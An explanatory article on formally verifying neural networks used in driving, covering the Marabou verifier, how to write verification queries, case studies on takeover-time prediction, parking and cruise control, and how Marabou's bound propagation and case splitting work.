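# Verifying neural networks that make driving decisions: the Marabou verifier, sensitivity analysis and the limits of the guarantees

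## The driving decision and the network behind it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training program sets from recorded examples. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the trained network will behave, so engineers usually judge it by testing it. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. Given enough time, it either proves that the condition holds for every input in the range or finds an input for which it fails.

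Such proofs would be useful for automated cars, which use some neural networks to interpret the road and others to assess the driver. Safe-SCAD (Safety of Shared Control in Autonomous Driving), a project of the University of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of York, worked on networks that assess the driver. According to the University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*, the project's networks predict how people behave when a car hands control back to them, including how quickly they react. Researchers on the project then examined one of these networks with a verifier called Marabou. The network is small and has few inputs, so readers can follow what a proof about it involves.

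### Testing and proof

Engineers test a network by running it on inputs with known answers and counting the mistakes. They can test only finitely many inputs, but speed, steering angle and gaze position vary continuously, so there are always untested inputs between the tested ones. Testers assume that nearby inputs produce similar outputs. That assumption is unreliable for neural networks, because a very small change to an input can sometimes flip the output.

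A proof covers a whole range of inputs at once. For example, x² + 1 is positive for every x between −1 and 1 because a square is never negative, so there is no need to test individual values. A verifier applies this general kind of reasoning to a neural network, which is a much more complicated function.

Proof does not replace testing. Testing on recorded drivers checks the network's output against real driving, whereas a proof shows only that the network meets a condition somebody wrote down. For example, a network that labelled every driver "fast" would provably meet any consistency requirement but would be useless.

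### How a ReLU classifier works

The Safe-SCAD networks are classifiers: they sort each input into one of a few classes. They are also feed-forward, meaning that numbers pass in one direction through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. Call the total z. The neuron then applies the function max(0, z), known as ReLU, which leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero. For a network with three such hidden layers, the whole calculation is

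h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁)
h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂)
h₃ = max(0, W₃h₂ + b₃)
s = W₄h₃ + b₄

Here x is the list of inputs, each W is a table of weights and each b is a list of biases. The output s contains one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which keeps them in the same order and so doesn't change the label. The label alone doesn't show the margin between the highest score and the next highest.

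ReLU makes proofs easier because the scores are a linear function of the inputs as long as no neuron's total crosses zero. The function bends only where a neuron switches on or off, so it consists of many flat pieces joined at their edges.

An invented network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes is enough to show the idea:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
score for "slow" = h₁
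score for "fast" = 2h₂

At the input (1, 0) both hidden neurons give 1. "Slow" scores 1, "fast" scores 2, and the label is "fast".

### Inputs as points, with boxes and balls around them

Each measured quantity that goes into a network is a feature. An input with two features is a point on a sheet of paper, and an input with 25 features is a point in a space of 25 dimensions. Suppose that x₁ in the invented network stands for the car's speed and x₂ for how long the driver's gaze rests on one spot. In raw units these are hard to compare, because a change of one mile per hour and a change of one millisecond have nothing to do with each other. Standard scaling deals with this by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation:

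scaled value = (raw value − mean) / standard deviation

If speeds average 40 mph with a standard deviation of 5, 45 mph becomes 1. If gaze fixations average 400 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 100, 400 milliseconds becomes 0. The point (1, 0) then represents a car at 45 mph with a driver whose fixations last 400 milliseconds. A distance of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

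The region in a proof is often a box. The L-infinity box of size ε around a centre c contains every point x with |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for each feature i, so all the features can vary at once. With ε = 0.1, the box around (1, 0) covers speeds from 44.5 to 45.5 mph and fixations from 390 to 410 milliseconds. Inside this box, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.2 and x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.8. "Slow" therefore scores at most 1.2 and "fast" at least 1.6, which proves that the label is "fast" everywhere in the box.

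If the box is widened to ε = 0.3, the label flips from "fast" to "slow" at the corner (0.7, 0.3), which represents a car at 43.5 mph with fixations of 430 milliseconds. There, "slow" scores 1.0 and "fast" scores 0.8. The inputs that flip the label fill less than 2% of the box, so a tester who tried 20 random points from it would have a 69% chance of missing all of them.

The other common region is the L2 ball, which contains every point whose straight-line distance from the centre c, √(Σ(xᵢ − cᵢ)²), is at most some radius r. With two features it is a disc. A disc of radius 0.3 fits inside the box of size 0.3 but leaves out the corners. In the invented network, the nearest point where the label changes is about 0.316 from the centre, so the claim that "the label holds within 0.3" is true for the disc but not for the box.

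The difference between the ball and the box grows quickly with the number of features. With 25 features, a corner of the box is five times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is, and the ball of radius ε fills only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the volume of the box of size ε. A guarantee that gives only ε is therefore hard to interpret without the region's shape and the scaling. For the same ε, a guarantee over the box is stronger, but the box also includes combinations that no real drive would produce, such as a car that has moved away from both edges of its lane at once.

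### Handing control back to the driver

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the person behind the wheel need not watch the road but must take over when the car reaches its limits. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* defines an automated lane keeping system, for Britain, as one that drives in place of the driver on motorway-type roads. Level 3 is still new for some large manufacturers. Volkswagen had only started testing in the Chinese city of Hefei by October 2026, with deliveries planned for 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

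When such a car meets something it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, an alarm that may use sound, light or vibration. Takeover time is how long the driver then takes to resume control, and the time budget is how long the car allows for this before it reaches the hazard. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) notes that experiments often use a budget of 7 seconds and that Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10.

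A fixed time budget for taking over control suits some drivers badly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an earlier analysis in which mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. The distribution has a long tail on the slow side, so a budget based on the average is too short for the slowest drivers. A very long budget can also cause problems, because a driver who sees no reason for the alarm may think it is false.

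They propose setting the budget separately for each occasion, as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer for braking or steering. In a simulator experiment with 57 people, Liang and colleagues found that buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds worked best for both safety and comfort. The car has to predict the takeover time because it must decide when to sound the alarm before it can observe the driver's reaction.

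In *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues suggest that the car could also use the prediction to warn the driver to pay less attention to the phone or book if the driver would need more time than the car's sensors can give. Safe-SCAD also designed a controller that issues alerts when a driver's attention drops too low.

### The Safe-SCAD study and its networks

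The project's data came from a fairly simple driving simulator with a 30-inch monitor and a gaming steering wheel. For *DeepTake*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2020) recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 and excluded three because of missing data. Each participant completed three trials, each with 15 takeover situations, while chatting, using a phone, reading or doing arithmetic. In every trial, six alarms were genuine, six were false, and three hazards appeared without an alarm. A genuine alarm sounded about 140 metres before the obstacle. Participants took control by pressing two buttons on the wheel, which marked the end of the takeover time.

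That makes 765 situations from 17 people. The team counts about two million observations by multiplying the situations by the 2,560 sensor readings in the ten seconds before each one. For learning how drivers differ from one another, the sample size is 17.

The setting also differed from Level 3, or conditional automation, in which the driver may stop watching the road. The experimenters told participants that they were responsible for the car's safety at all times and had to stay attentive. People who had stopped watching might well take longer to respond. Moreover, a button press is an early sign of readiness. In their review, Liang and colleagues prefer to end the measurement at the first deliberate steering or braking, partly because the time people take to get physically ready varies little between situations. Pakdamanian and colleagues list the basic simulator and the lack of road data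 among their limitations.

In *Formal Analysis of a Neural Network Predictor in Shared-Control Autonomous Driving* (2021), John Grese, Corina Pasareanu and Erfan Pakdamanian used the project's data to analyse a network that predicts takeover time. It has 25 input features from eye tracking, the car's controls and its position in the lane. Its three hidden layers have 21, 18 and 11 ReLU neurons, and it outputs five scores, one for each class of takeover time from fastest to slowest. A fully connected network of this shape is tiny, with 50 ReLUs and 1,211 weights and biases. The predictor's accuracy is about 86%.

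This network is different from DeepTake, the project's better-known set of models, although Pakdamanian and colleagues mention a Marabou analysis in the DeepTake paper too. DeepTake uses separate networks to predict whether the driver will respond to the request, how soon, and how well they will then steer around the obstacle. Those networks have 45 hidden neurons, compared with 50 in this one, and take additional inputs, including heart rate, skin response and a questionnaire about stress and workload.

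| Network | Hidden layers | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grese, Pasareanu and Pakdamanian | 21, 18, 11 | takeover time, five classes | about 86% |
| DeepTake, intention | 23, 14, 8 | respond or not | 96% |
| DeepTake, time | 23, 14, 8 | takeover time, three classes | 93% |
| DeepTake, quality | 23, 14, 8 | quality of steering, three classes | 83% |

DeepTake reached 93% accuracy with three classes of takeover time (under 2,600 milliseconds, 2,600 to 6,100, and over 6,100). When the team added limits at 1,500 and 4,700 milliseconds to make five classes, accuracy fell to 77%. The 2021 network reached 86% with five classes, but it used different inputs, so comparing the two figures does not show which design is better.

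### Why calling a slow driver fast is the dangerous mistake

Accuracy gives all wrong labels the same weight, but some are much more dangerous on the road than others. Suppose a car sets its warning time by adding a 5-second buffer to the upper limit of the predicted class. If the network puts a driver in DeepTake's fastest class, under 1.5 seconds, the car sounds the alarm 6.5 seconds before the hazard. If the driver actually belongs in the slowest class and needs more than 6.1 seconds, less than 0.4 seconds remains for braking or steering. The simulator's layout was about as tight, since a car travelling at 47 mph, the top speed the experimenters allowed, covers 140 metres in 6.7 seconds.

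If the network instead labels a fast driver as slow, the driver gets an early alarm and has several seconds to spare. People who keep hearing alarms for no visible reason may start to ignore them, but this harm builds up over many drives, which leaves time to correct it. A slow driver labelled as fast can crash the first time it happens.

A verifier can prove or disprove a specific claim about the network, such as that no input within a given box around a slow driver's recorded data receives the label "fast". Someone has to choose the region and the forbidden label for each such claim. A verifier cannot prove that the network is always right about drivers, because the right answer depends on a person and not on the network's weights.

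## Stating what the network must do

To check a claim with Marabou, engineers must first express it as a query, which is a search for an input in a given region whose output satisfies given conditions. They usually want to know that a requirement holds for every input, so they negate it and search for a counterexample. To check that no input in a box receives the label "fast", for example, they search for an input in the box that does.

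A requirement states that for every input x in a region R, the network's output f(x) has a property P. To check this, the verifier searches for an x in R whose output lacks P. The requirement holds if no such x exists.

A verifier can give two definite answers, UNSAT (unsatisfiable) and SAT (satisfiable). When the query describes unwanted behavior, UNSAT means that no input in the region produces it, so the requirement holds throughout the region. SAT means that such an input exists, and Marabou returns it as a counterexample to the requirement. The program may also run out of time, which leaves the question open however long the search lasted.

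In the invented network from the previous section, the label at (1, 0) is "fast". To check whether it stays "fast" throughout the box of size 0.1, the engineer enters the four sides of the box and the condition that "slow" scores at least as much as "fast". The answer is UNSAT, as the earlier arithmetic showed. For the box of size 0.3, the answer is SAT, and the verifier might return the corner (0.7, 0.3) or any other input in the box that meets the condition.

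Engineers mostly write the region and the output conditions as linear inequalities, which compare weighted sums of variables with a constant. A box needs only two per feature. An L2 ball is defined using squared terms, which aren't linear, and this is one reason boxes are more common in this work.

### One query for each wrong label

The Safe-SCAD takeover network outputs five scores, from s₁ for the fastest class of driver to s₅ for the slowest. A requirement that every input in some box receive the slowest label fails if any of those inputs gives s₁ ≥ s₅, s₂ ≥ s₅, s₃ ≥ s₅ or s₄ ≥ s₅. Each of these is a single linear inequality, so the usual approach is to run four queries over the box, one for each wrong label. The requirement is proved only if all four return UNSAT. If three return UNSAT and one times out, some input in the box could still receive the remaining wrong label.

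The engineer can check for the worst mistake, labeling a slow driver "fastest", with one query. The label is "fastest" when s₁ is at least as large as each of the other scores, so the engineer puts all four inequalities into the same query. An UNSAT result proves that no input in the box receives that label. This claim is weaker than the previous one, since the network could still assign the second-fastest class.

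These inequalities include ties. An UNSAT answer therefore also rules out ties, but a SAT answer may reflect only a tie between two scores, so it is worth running the network on the returned input to see which label it assigns.

Because softmax keeps the scores in the same order, engineers who care only about the winning label can remove it and compare the scores directly. This spares the verifier a function that isn't made of flat pieces. They cannot do so if the requirement concerns one of the probabilities that softmax produces:

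pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₅))

Whether p₁ exceeds 0.9, for instance, depends on all five scores through their exponentials.

### The query in Python and in VNN-LIB

Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe the current version of the verifier, which people can use from the programming language Python. It reads networks in ONNX, a file format for trained networks that most verifiers now accept. If a file called toy.onnx contains the invented network, the query for the larger box looks like this:

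```
from maraboupy import Marabou
from maraboupy.MarabouPythonic import *

Q = Marabou.read_onnx("toy.onnx")
X = Q.inputVars[0].flatten()
Y = Q.outputVars[0].flatten()   # Y[0] is "slow", Y[1] is "fast"

Q.setLowerBound(X[0], 0.7)
Q.setUpperBound(X[0], 1.3)
Q.setLowerBound(X[1], -0.3)
Q.setUpperBound(X[1], 0.3)
Q.addConstraint(Var(Y[0]) >= Var(Y[1]))
Q.solve()
```

A script like this works only with Marabou. VNN-LIB is a common language for queries, so that people can put the same question to different verifiers. In version 2.0, which Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced in December 2025, the body of the same query is:

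```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.7))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.3))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -0.3))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.3))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

The first version of the language had no formal grammar, and developers of different verifiers ended up with incompatible variants, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026). People writing specifications also had no way to state which kind of numbers they meant. A network in a car calculates with rounded numbers, whereas many verifiers treat it as a function on exact real numbers. In version 2.0, writers can use the word "real" to explicitly allow this, accepting that rounding could make the verifier's answer wrong.

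Marabou 2.0 also lets a query contain the same network twice. Some rules for a takeover predictor need this because they compare the network's outputs for two different inputs. For example, the predicted takeover time must not get shorter when the driver looks away for longer and nothing else changes. Users of version 1.0 had to merge the two copies into a single ONNX file first.

A VNN-LIB file does not contain the network, so the user supplies both files when starting the verifier. The same query would also run on an older network with inputs and outputs of the same shape, so anyone who reports a result should record exactly which network file was used.

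### Six forbidden parking manoeuvres

The rules so far concern labels, but a network that controls a car outputs numbers, and a rule about it usually specifies a range of commands that it must not give. Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used Marabou to check such rules in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*. Their network learned to park by trial and error in a driving simulator and succeeded in 96% of attempts. It receives 61 distance readings from a lidar, a laser sensor on the roof, along with some signals from the car. Each decision uses the latest five sets of readings. The outputs are throttle, brake, steering and reverse, each from −1 to 1.

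The team took one moment from each of three successful parking attempts and wrote two forbidden commands for each moment. All six commands also include the condition that the brake value is at most 0.01.

| Query | Other vehicles | Forbidden command |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | on both sides of the space | forward, throttle at least 0.9, hard left |
| A2 | on both sides of the space | forward, throttle at least 0.9, hard right |
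| B1 | behind | reverse, throttle 0.05 to 0.5 |
| B2 | behind | reverse, throttle at least 0.75 |
| C1 | two on the left | forward, throttle at least 0.25, hard left |
| C2 | two on the left | reverse, throttle at least 0.25, hard right |

All six queries came back UNSAT when the readings had no noise. They cover only three recorded inputs, because the team leaves ranges of inputs to future work. A network gives one output for each input, so running it three times and reading off the commands would have settled all six queries without a verifier.

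The list also has gaps. B1 and B2 both allow the car to reverse towards the vehicle behind with a throttle of 0.6. The text describes C1 and C2 as checks against strong left and right turns, but C2 as printed has the car in reverse, so no query covers a hard right turn while driving forward in that scene.

Bellotti and colleagues then added random noise to the lidar readings. They ran 1,000 trials for each noise test and counted the SAT and UNSAT verdicts. With one type of noise, the network gave the command forbidden by A1 in 11% of cases. At higher noise levels it often kept the car still, and the share of UNSAT verdicts rose again in almost all the tests. The researchers see this as promising because a stationary car can safely ask the driver to take over.

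These percentages are estimates from samples, since each trial checks one noisy input. Even 1,000 UNSAT verdicts in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. To prove that the rules hold for all noise within given limits, the team would have to give each reading a range and run one query over the whole region. The rules also only forbid certain movements, so a network that never moved the car would satisfy all of them.

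### Rules for adaptive cruise control

Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues did check whole regions in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, using a different verifier, NeVer2. They trained small networks to imitate an adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows the car down behind other vehicles. The networks take the car's own speed (0 to 50 metres per second), the relative speed of the car ahead (−50 to 50) and the distance to it (0 to 150 metres), and output an acceleration.

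The first property, OutBounds, is that the acceleration always stays between −3 and 1 metres per second squared, the limits of the original controller. Near0 is that the car does not accelerate when it is too close to the one ahead, and Far0 that it does not brake when it is far away. The team checked both with no tolerance around the safe distance and with a tolerance of 20 metres. With NeVer2 in its exact setting, the results were:

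| Hidden neurons | OutBounds | Near0, no tolerance | Far0, no tolerance | Near0, 20 m | Far0, 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10 | holds | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| 50, 40 | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 20, 20, 20, 10 | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails |

NeVer2 also has faster, approximate settings, in which "False" means only that it found no proof. For the network with four hidden layers, the approximate settings gave "False" for Near0 with the 20-metre tolerance, and the exact setting then proved the property. An approximate "False" is therefore closer to a timeout than to Marabou's SAT, which comes with a counterexample.

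There is a more serious problem with Near0 and Far0. Demarchi and colleagues define the safe distance as a time gap multiplied by the car's own speed, plus a fixed margin. With the values behind these results, a gap of 1.5 seconds and a margin of 5 metres, a car travelling at 30 metres per second should stay 50 metres behind the next one. The formulas they print for the two properties use the relative speed instead:

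too close: 1.5 × relative speed + 5 ≥ distance + tolerance
far away: 1.5 × relative speed + 5 ≤ distance − tolerance

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 10 metres apart. The relative speed is zero, so the left-hand side is 5. With no tolerance, the car ahead counts as far away even though it is dangerously close, and under Far0 the car behind must not brake. The relative speed is defined as positive when the car ahead is faster, so Near0 with the 20-metre tolerance applies only if the car ahead is pulling away by at least 10 metres per second. If NeVer2 checked the formulas as printed, the proof for the network with four hidden layers covers no situation in which the car is catching up with another. The failures are also hard to interpret, because a network that perfectly copied a sensible cruise control could break Far0.

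### How a wrong query shows itself

A wrong formula like this causes no error message, because it is still a valid query. An engineer is more likely to notice the mistake after a SAT answer, which comes with a counterexample that may look strange. An UNSAT answer comes with no example, so a mistake that makes the region too small or empty can easily pass for a successful proof.

Impossible combinations of features usually lead to false alarms. The cruise control study limits the two speeds separately, so its region includes a stationary car with a relative speed of −50, which would require the vehicle ahead to be reversing at 180 kilometres per hour. In half of the speed combinations, the vehicle ahead is either reversing or travelling faster than the 50 metres per second allowed for the car itself. Engineers learn little about real traffic from a counterexample in that half. Adding the condition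 that the two speeds sum to between 0 and 50 removes these cases. UNSAT answers are valid even without this condition, because a proof for the larger region also covers the realistic part.

Categorical features cause a similar problem. Suppose a network receives the lane type as 0 for left, 1 for middle and 2 for right. A verifier treats this feature like any other number and may return a counterexample in lane 0.5. Running a separate query for each lane type, with the value fixed, solves this. A query can also miss the other lanes entirely. A box of size 0.1 around a car in the middle lane only lets the lane type vary from 0.9 to 1.1, so an UNSAT answer might look like proof that the lane doesn't matter when the query covered only one lane.

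Mistakes with scaled units can make a query too narrow or too wide. In the earlier example, one scaled unit of gaze fixation was 100 milliseconds. An engineer who wants to allow a change of 100 milliseconds might think in seconds and write 0.1. The query then covers only 10 milliseconds, and an UNSAT answer supports only a tenth of the intended range. Someone who wants to allow a change of 1 mile per hour and writes 1 allows 5 miles per hour instead, and the verifier may return a counterexample that lies outside the requirement. Output limits can be misread in the same way. The parking rules require a brake value of at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. If −1 stands for a released pedal, then 0.01 is about half-pressed. An engineer can catch most of these mistakes by converting every limit back into physical units before the run, or by checking that recorded drives that should fall in the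 region do.

The most deceptive fault is a vacuous property, which is true only because no input can test it. Roy and colleagues define a query as unsatisfiable when no input meets all its conditions. If the input conditions contradict one another, the verdict is therefore UNSAT for any network. In the printed Near0 formula, the left-hand side can never exceed 80, so every network would pass with a tolerance of 100 metres. Engineers can check for an empty input region by deleting the output condition and running the query again. The result should be SAT, since any input in the region now satisfies the query. If it is still UNSAT, the region is empty.

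### Writing the rule in physical units

Many of these mistakes arise because people think about driving in metres and seconds, while a verifier works with lists of scaled numbers. The embedding is the step that turns the physical quantities into the network's inputs. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the physical quantities with proofs about the inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that people can state rules in physical terms only if the specification language lets them include the embedding.

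Vehicle is a language that does so. Its authors' example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind that pushes it sideways. A network receives the current and the previous sensor reading of the car's distance from the centre line, x and y, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The sensor can be wrong by 0.25 metres, so a car on the road gives readings between −3.25 and 3.25. The rule for the network is:

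if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |output + 2x − y| < 1.25

The expression 2x − y is where the car would be next if it kept drifting at the same rate, so the output has to cancel most of that drift. The network itself receives scaled readings, (x + 4)/8 and (y + 4)/8. The user writes this scaling into the specification once and states everything else in metres. Vehicle then works out the queries for Marabou, in which 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625 and −3.25 becomes 0.09375. There are two queries because the output can break the rule by being too high or too low. With x₀ and x₁ for the scaled readings, the unwanted conditions are:

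output + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25
output + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75

A reader would not recognise these two lines as a rule about staying on the road, and could easily miss an error in one of the constants. Vehicle generates the lines automatically and converts any counterexample back into metres. It can also use the same specification to train the network, but this does not guarantee that the network will obey the rule.

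The specification can then become part of a larger proof about the car. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) export it to four theorem provers, programs in which people write proofs that a computer checks. In each one, they prove that any controller that obeys the rule keeps the car on the road forever, provided that the wind shifts by no more than 1 unit per time step and the sensor error stays within its limit. Marabou completes the proof by showing that this particular network obeys the rule.

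Vehicle does not extend what Marabou can prove. If a specification multiplies two variables, or has the form "for every driver there is a time budget such that…", Vehicle rejects it with an explanation, because Marabou's queries cannot express it. Vehicle also doesn't check units. A speed and a distance are both plain numbers in the language, so the cruise control formula with the wrong speed would compile without a warning.

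## How Marabou answers a query

A network without ReLUs would be easy to verify. Its scores would be linear functions of the inputs, and fast standard methods can determine whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. Each ReLU adds a choice between two linear pieces, so the number of combinations doubles with each one. Marabou first computes bounds that hold for all the combinations at once. If those bounds aren't enough to answer the query, it splits the query into cases.

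A network with one input and three ReLUs is enough to show each stage:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), with x from −2 to 2

The query is whether y can reach 1.5. On a graph, the output is zero up to x = −1, rises to a peak of 1 at x = 0, falls back to zero at x = 1 and stays there. Since y never exceeds 1, the correct answer is UNSAT. A network with 25 inputs can't be graphed this way, so a verifier has to calculate the answer.

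### From network to constraints

Marabou represents each ReLU by two variables, z for the total that goes in and h for the value that comes out. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced this pairing for Marabou's predecessor, a verifier that was also named Reluplex. The example becomes:

−2 ≤ x ≤ 2 and y ≥ 1.5
z₁ = x + 1
z₂ = x
z₃ = x − 1
y = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃
h₁ = max(0, z₁), h₂ = max(0, z₂), h₃ = max(0, z₃)

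Only the last line is nonlinear. A ReLU has two phases, active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. Once the phase of every ReLU is known, the whole query is linear.

The Safe-SCAD takeover predictor, with 25 inputs, 50 ReLUs and five scores, is encoded as 55 linear equations and 50 ReLU constraints over 130 variables. A solver that tried every combination of phases would have to solve 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) linear problems, which would take more than 35 years at a million problems per second.

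### Preprocessing

Marabou begins by simplifying the query. It merges variables that always have the same value, such as x and z₂ in the example, and removes constants. It also passes bounds repeatedly through all the constraints. If this shows that some z can only be positive, or only negative, Marabou replaces its ReLU with a linear equation.

Bounds can propagate backwards from the output as well as forwards from the input. In the example, h₂ is at least 0 and h₃ is at most 1, so y can reach 1.5 only if h₁ is at least 0.5, which means x is at least −0.5. By similar arithmetic, h₂ and x are both at most 1.25. A second round with these limits narrows x to between 0.25 and 0.5. In that range h₁ is at most 1.5, h₂ is at least 0.25 and h₃ is zero, so y is at most 1. This contradicts y ≥ 1.5 and proves UNSAT before the main search begins.

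Queries about larger networks are seldom settled this easily. When an equation has dozens of terms, uncertainty about the other terms usually leaves little to infer about any one of them. The rest of the example uses only bounds calculated forwards through the network, in order to show the later stages.

The preprocessor also prepares for later case splits. For each ReLU, it can add a variable s = h − z, which is never negative. Marabou can then assume that the ReLU is active by setting the upper bound of s to zero, or that it is inactive by setting the upper bound of h to zero. A split therefore changes a bound without adding an equation. In the description of Marabou 2.0, Wu and colleagues report that this more than halved the running time of the linear solver.

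### Bound propagation

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a range that the network's values cannot leave as long as the input stays in the given region. The simplest version uses intervals. In the example they are:

| Neuron | Range of z | Range of h | Upper line for h |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 1) | −1 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0.75(x + 2) |
| ReLU(x) | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0.5(x + 2) |
| ReLU(x − 1) | −3 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.25(x + 2) |

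The largest y that the bounds allow is 3 − 2 × 0 + 1 = 4. Since 4 is more than 1.5, the bounds don't settle the query. The bound of 4 is loose because h₁ is 3 only when x is 2 and h₂ is 0 only when x is zero or negative, so the two values cannot occur together.

DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods, keep track of such connections by using lines instead of plain numbers. If z lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, then

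αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin with slope α. Together they form a relaxation, a set of linear constraints that allows every real behaviour of the neuron and some impossible ones. The method substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until the output is bounded in terms of the inputs alone.

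In the example, the upper lines for h₁ and h₃ add up to x + 2. Because y contains −2h₂, its upper bound uses the lower line for h₂:

y ≤ x + 2 − 2αx

The right-hand side reaches 4 both when α = 0 (at x = 2) and when α = 1 (at x = −2). With α = 0.5 the x terms cancel, and the bound is 2 for every x. DeepPoly uses a simple rule to set each slope to 0 or 1, so its bound here is 4, no better than the interval bound. A verifier that tunes the slopes can find the tighter bound of 2.

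Marabou 2.0 offers seven ways to compute bounds and uses DeepPoly/CROWN by default. It recomputes the bounds whenever the search reaches a new case, because the extra assumption usually tightens them.

### The linear program

Marabou can also apply all the linear constraints together, solving a linear program to check whether any point satisfies them all. For each undecided ReLU, the constraints are h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line. These enclose a triangle in the (z, h) plane, so this approximation is often called the triangle relaxation.

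For the example, the triangles give

y ≤ x + 2 − 2 max(0, x)

This is largest at x = 0, where it equals 2, so the linear program has solutions with y ≥ 1.5. One of them is x = 0, h₁ = 1.5, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 0.5. It isn't a counterexample, because the real network at x = 0 has h₁ = 1, h₃ = 0 and an output of 1. If the linear program had no solution, the answer would be UNSAT, because the triangles include everything the network can do.

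Marabou solves linear programs with the simplex method. The method writes some variables, called basic variables, as weighted sums of the others and gives every variable a value that satisfies the equations. If a basic variable is outside its bounds, the method looks for another variable in its equation that can change in a way that moves the basic variable towards them. It swaps the roles of the two variables, a step called a pivot, and then adjusts the values. If no variable in the equation can change in this way, the constraints contradict one another. For example, if y has to rise from 1 to 1.5 but h₁ is already at its maximum and h₂ and h₃ are fixed at zero, y cannot reach 1.5.

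### Looking for a real counterexample

The simplex method handles only the linear constraints, so its solution usually violates some ReLUs. Reluplex repairs them one at a time. In the example, it might start at x = 0 with every h at zero, which makes y zero. It raises h₁ to 1.5 to satisfy y ≥ 1.5, but z₁ is only 1, so the first ReLU is violated. Moving x to 0.5 repairs it but raises z₂ to 0.5 while h₂ is still 0, which violates the second ReLU. Setting h₂ to 0.5 repairs that one but lowers y to 0.5, below the required 1.5, so the repairs start over. When such repairs don't resolve the query, Reluplex has to split on a ReLU.

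Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, proposed measuring all the errors together. Their procedure, DeepSoI, tries to minimise the total violation of the ReLU constraints. For the example, this total can be written as

(h₁ − max(0, z₁)) + (h₂ − max(0, z₂)) + (h₃ − max(0, z₃))

Inside the triangles, none of the three terms can be negative, so the sum is zero only when every ReLU's output is correct. At the solution above, the sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. The search can lower it to 0.5 by setting h₃ to zero. It can't go lower, because the real output never exceeds 1 and the other 0.5 has to come from errors.

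The sum isn't linear, so the simplex method can't minimise it directly. DeepSoI therefore assigns a phase to each ReLU, which turns each term into either h − z or h. It minimises the resulting linear function, then changes some of the phases, partly at random, and minimises again. If the sum reaches zero, the values describe a real run of the network, and Marabou returns SAT with the input. If the query had been whether y can reach 0.8, DeepSoI could have stopped at x = 0, where the real output is 1.

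A sum that stays above zero doesn't prove UNSAT, because the random search may have missed a solution. Marabou then has to split. DeepSoI has replaced the Reluplex repairs as Marabou's default, and the Marabou 2.0 team reports that DeepSoI consistently did better in their tests.

### Case splits and backtracking

A case split divides a query into two, one with a chosen ReLU active and the other with it inactive. The original query is SAT if either of the two is SAT, and UNSAT only if both are UNSAT.

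Splitting on ReLU(x) settles the example. In the inactive half, x runs from −2 to 0 and h₂ is zero. The input to ReLU(x − 1) is always negative, so h₃ is also zero and y = h₁, which is at most 1.

In the active half, x runs from 0 to 2 and h₂ equals x. The input to ReLU(x + 1) is always positive, so h₁ equals x + 1. For the third ReLU, z₃ now lies between −1 and 1, which gives a new upper line of x/2. Therefore

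y ≤ (x + 1) − 2x + x/2 = 1 − x/2

This is at most 1. Neither half can reach 1.5, so the answer is UNSAT.

Intervals alone would still give 4 in the active half, so the proof also needs the lines. Three ReLUs have eight combinations of phases, but Marabou checks only two cases because each assumption also fixes the phase of another neuron.

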